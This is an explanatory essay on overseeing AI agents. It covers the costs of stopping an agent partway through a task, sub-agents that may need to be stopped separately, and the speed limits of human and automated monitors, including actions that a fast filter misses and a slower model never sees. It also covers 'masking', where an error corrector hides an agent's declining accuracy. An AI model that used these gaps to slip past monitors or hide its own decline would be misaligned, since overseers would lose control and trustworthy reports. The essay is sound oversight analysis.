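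Stopping an agent can do damage even when the stop is justified. If the owner stops the agent at noon, it has copied 60 batches, and the other 100 are still only in the old database. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), a law article, notes that ending an agent's work may be costly or impractical when much depends on it. The owner can reduce the damage by letting the agent finish its current batch, or by having a program block only the suspicious action. Claude Code's classifier blocks single actions, and Anthropic says the user is eventually asked for permission if the agent keeps trying.

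The stop must also halt the billing run, since that is what would cause the harm. Chan and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have to be stopped separately, and that there are no methods for determining when an agent has created one. The owner should test her automatic stop on a copy of the system, because she can't otherwise be sure that it works or how long it takes.

### Can monitoring keep up with speed and scale?

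Kolt argues that human oversight and monitoring are not enough on their own to govern AI agents. Monitoring is seldom complete even with human agents, because full information costs too much or requires expertise that the delegator lacks. Highly capable AI agents would cost even more to monitor, especially if they worked at superhuman speed and scale, and they might act in ways nobody predicted. Kolt also cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see a basic problem in relying on people to monitor systems that are meant to outperform people. Too much human oversight would also defeat the purpose of using an agent.

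Automated monitors can work faster and on a larger scale too, which largely solves the problem of scale. OpenAI's monitor, for example, read tens of millions of coding sessions. Kolt also acknowledges that developers can design AI agents to record everything they do, which makes them easier to follow than people in some respects.

Speed is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent acts every half second and a monitor needs two seconds to judge each action. If the agent waits for approval, its work takes five times as long. If it doesn't wait, it takes about four more actions before the monitor has judged the first. A fast filter in front of the slower model, as in Claude Code, would reduce the delay, but any bad action the filter missed would never reach the slower model.

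Kolt considers AI monitors promising but potentially dangerous, because they have the same weaknesses as other AI agents. Agents built on the same model make overlapping errors, which supports this concern. A monitor's failure could also have wider consequences if people trust agents more because they are monitored.

Kolt also objects that monitoring identifies problems without preventing or penalising them. This is true of a monitor that only reports, but an approval gate prevents the action it blocks, and an automatic stop can prevent what would have followed. Kolt adds in a footnote that monitoring may change an agent's behaviour.

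Kolt also points out that some work is hard to evaluate, and faster monitors do little to change this. If an agent running an online shop lowers its prices, it may take months to find out whether this was a good decision. The migration is easier to judge because the owner can recognise a wrong address herself.

Kolt is therefore right that an owner shouldn't rely on human checks alone, and automated monitors only partly solve the problem. The owner of a fast agent should begin by limiting its permissions, because these limits work at any speed. More thorough safeguards may be too expensive for some users. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become "a luxury good", and they propose a minimum level of reliability for everyone and mandatory checks for tasks such as making financial transactions and handling health data.

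### Corrections that hide a decline

Suppose the agent also has to rewrite old addresses in a standard form, and a second program corrects its mistakes before the owner sees them. She may then judge the agent by work that is partly the second program's. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this "masking". In the paper's example, an agent's record shows that it is right 66.7% of the time, and a corrector catches 70% of its errors. The share of correct results after correction is

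66.7% + 0.7 × 33.3% = 90%

The agent looks 1.35 times as competent as it does on its own record (90% divided by 66.7%). That record is a cautious estimate, because Azevedo assumes that old evidence loses weight and that an agent with no evidence scores zero, which lowers the score from a true accuracy of 80%. If the agent's uncorrected work were right 80% of the time, the corrected results would be 94% right and the ratio would be just under 1.2.

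Masking matters most when the agent gets worse. If the provider replaces the model and the agent's accuracy falls from 66.7% to 50%, the share of right addresses after correction falls only from 90% to 85%. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant drop, the owner would need about 680 corrected addresses from before the change and 680 from after it, compared with about 130 uncorrected addresses from each period.

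She may also correct less because the results are good. If she wants at least 80% of the addresses to be right, the second program has to cover 57% of them at the agent's old accuracy and 86% at the new one. If it covers 60%, the share of right addresses falls from 81% to 71% when the model changes.

Azevedo's paper rests on theory and simulation. In its simulations, a rule that relied on corrected results gave the agent 36% too much authority. But they made the same assumptions as the theory, including that the corrector catches a fixed share of errors and that agents never adapt to it. Azevedo also analysed a partly realistic reconstruction of a software workflow with 2,400 items. At the review stage, 62% of the work was right before correction and 90% after it, a ratio of 1.45. The basic arithmetic holds wherever someone repairs errors before counting them, but the paper doesn't show how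 often this leads companies to overlook a decline.

To avoid masking, Azevedo recommends recording results before and after correction, and using the uncorrected results to decide how much freedom the agent gets. The corrector's log is not enough for this because it shows only the errors the corrector caught. If the corrector catches 70% of the errors, it changes 23.3% of the addresses, so the agent appears to be right 76.7% of the time. The owner has to divide 23.3% by the catch rate to find the true error rate of 33.3%. If the catch rate then drops to 50% without her noticing, the corrector changes only 16.7% of the addresses, and the agent seems to have improved.

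She therefore needs someone to set aside a random sample before anyone corrects it, and to judge it carefully. She could also test the agent separately on addresses whose correct form she already knows. Checking 130 addresses at a minute each takes a little over two hours. Few customers benefit directly from this check, so a busy owner may be tempted to skip it, especially while the corrected results still look good.
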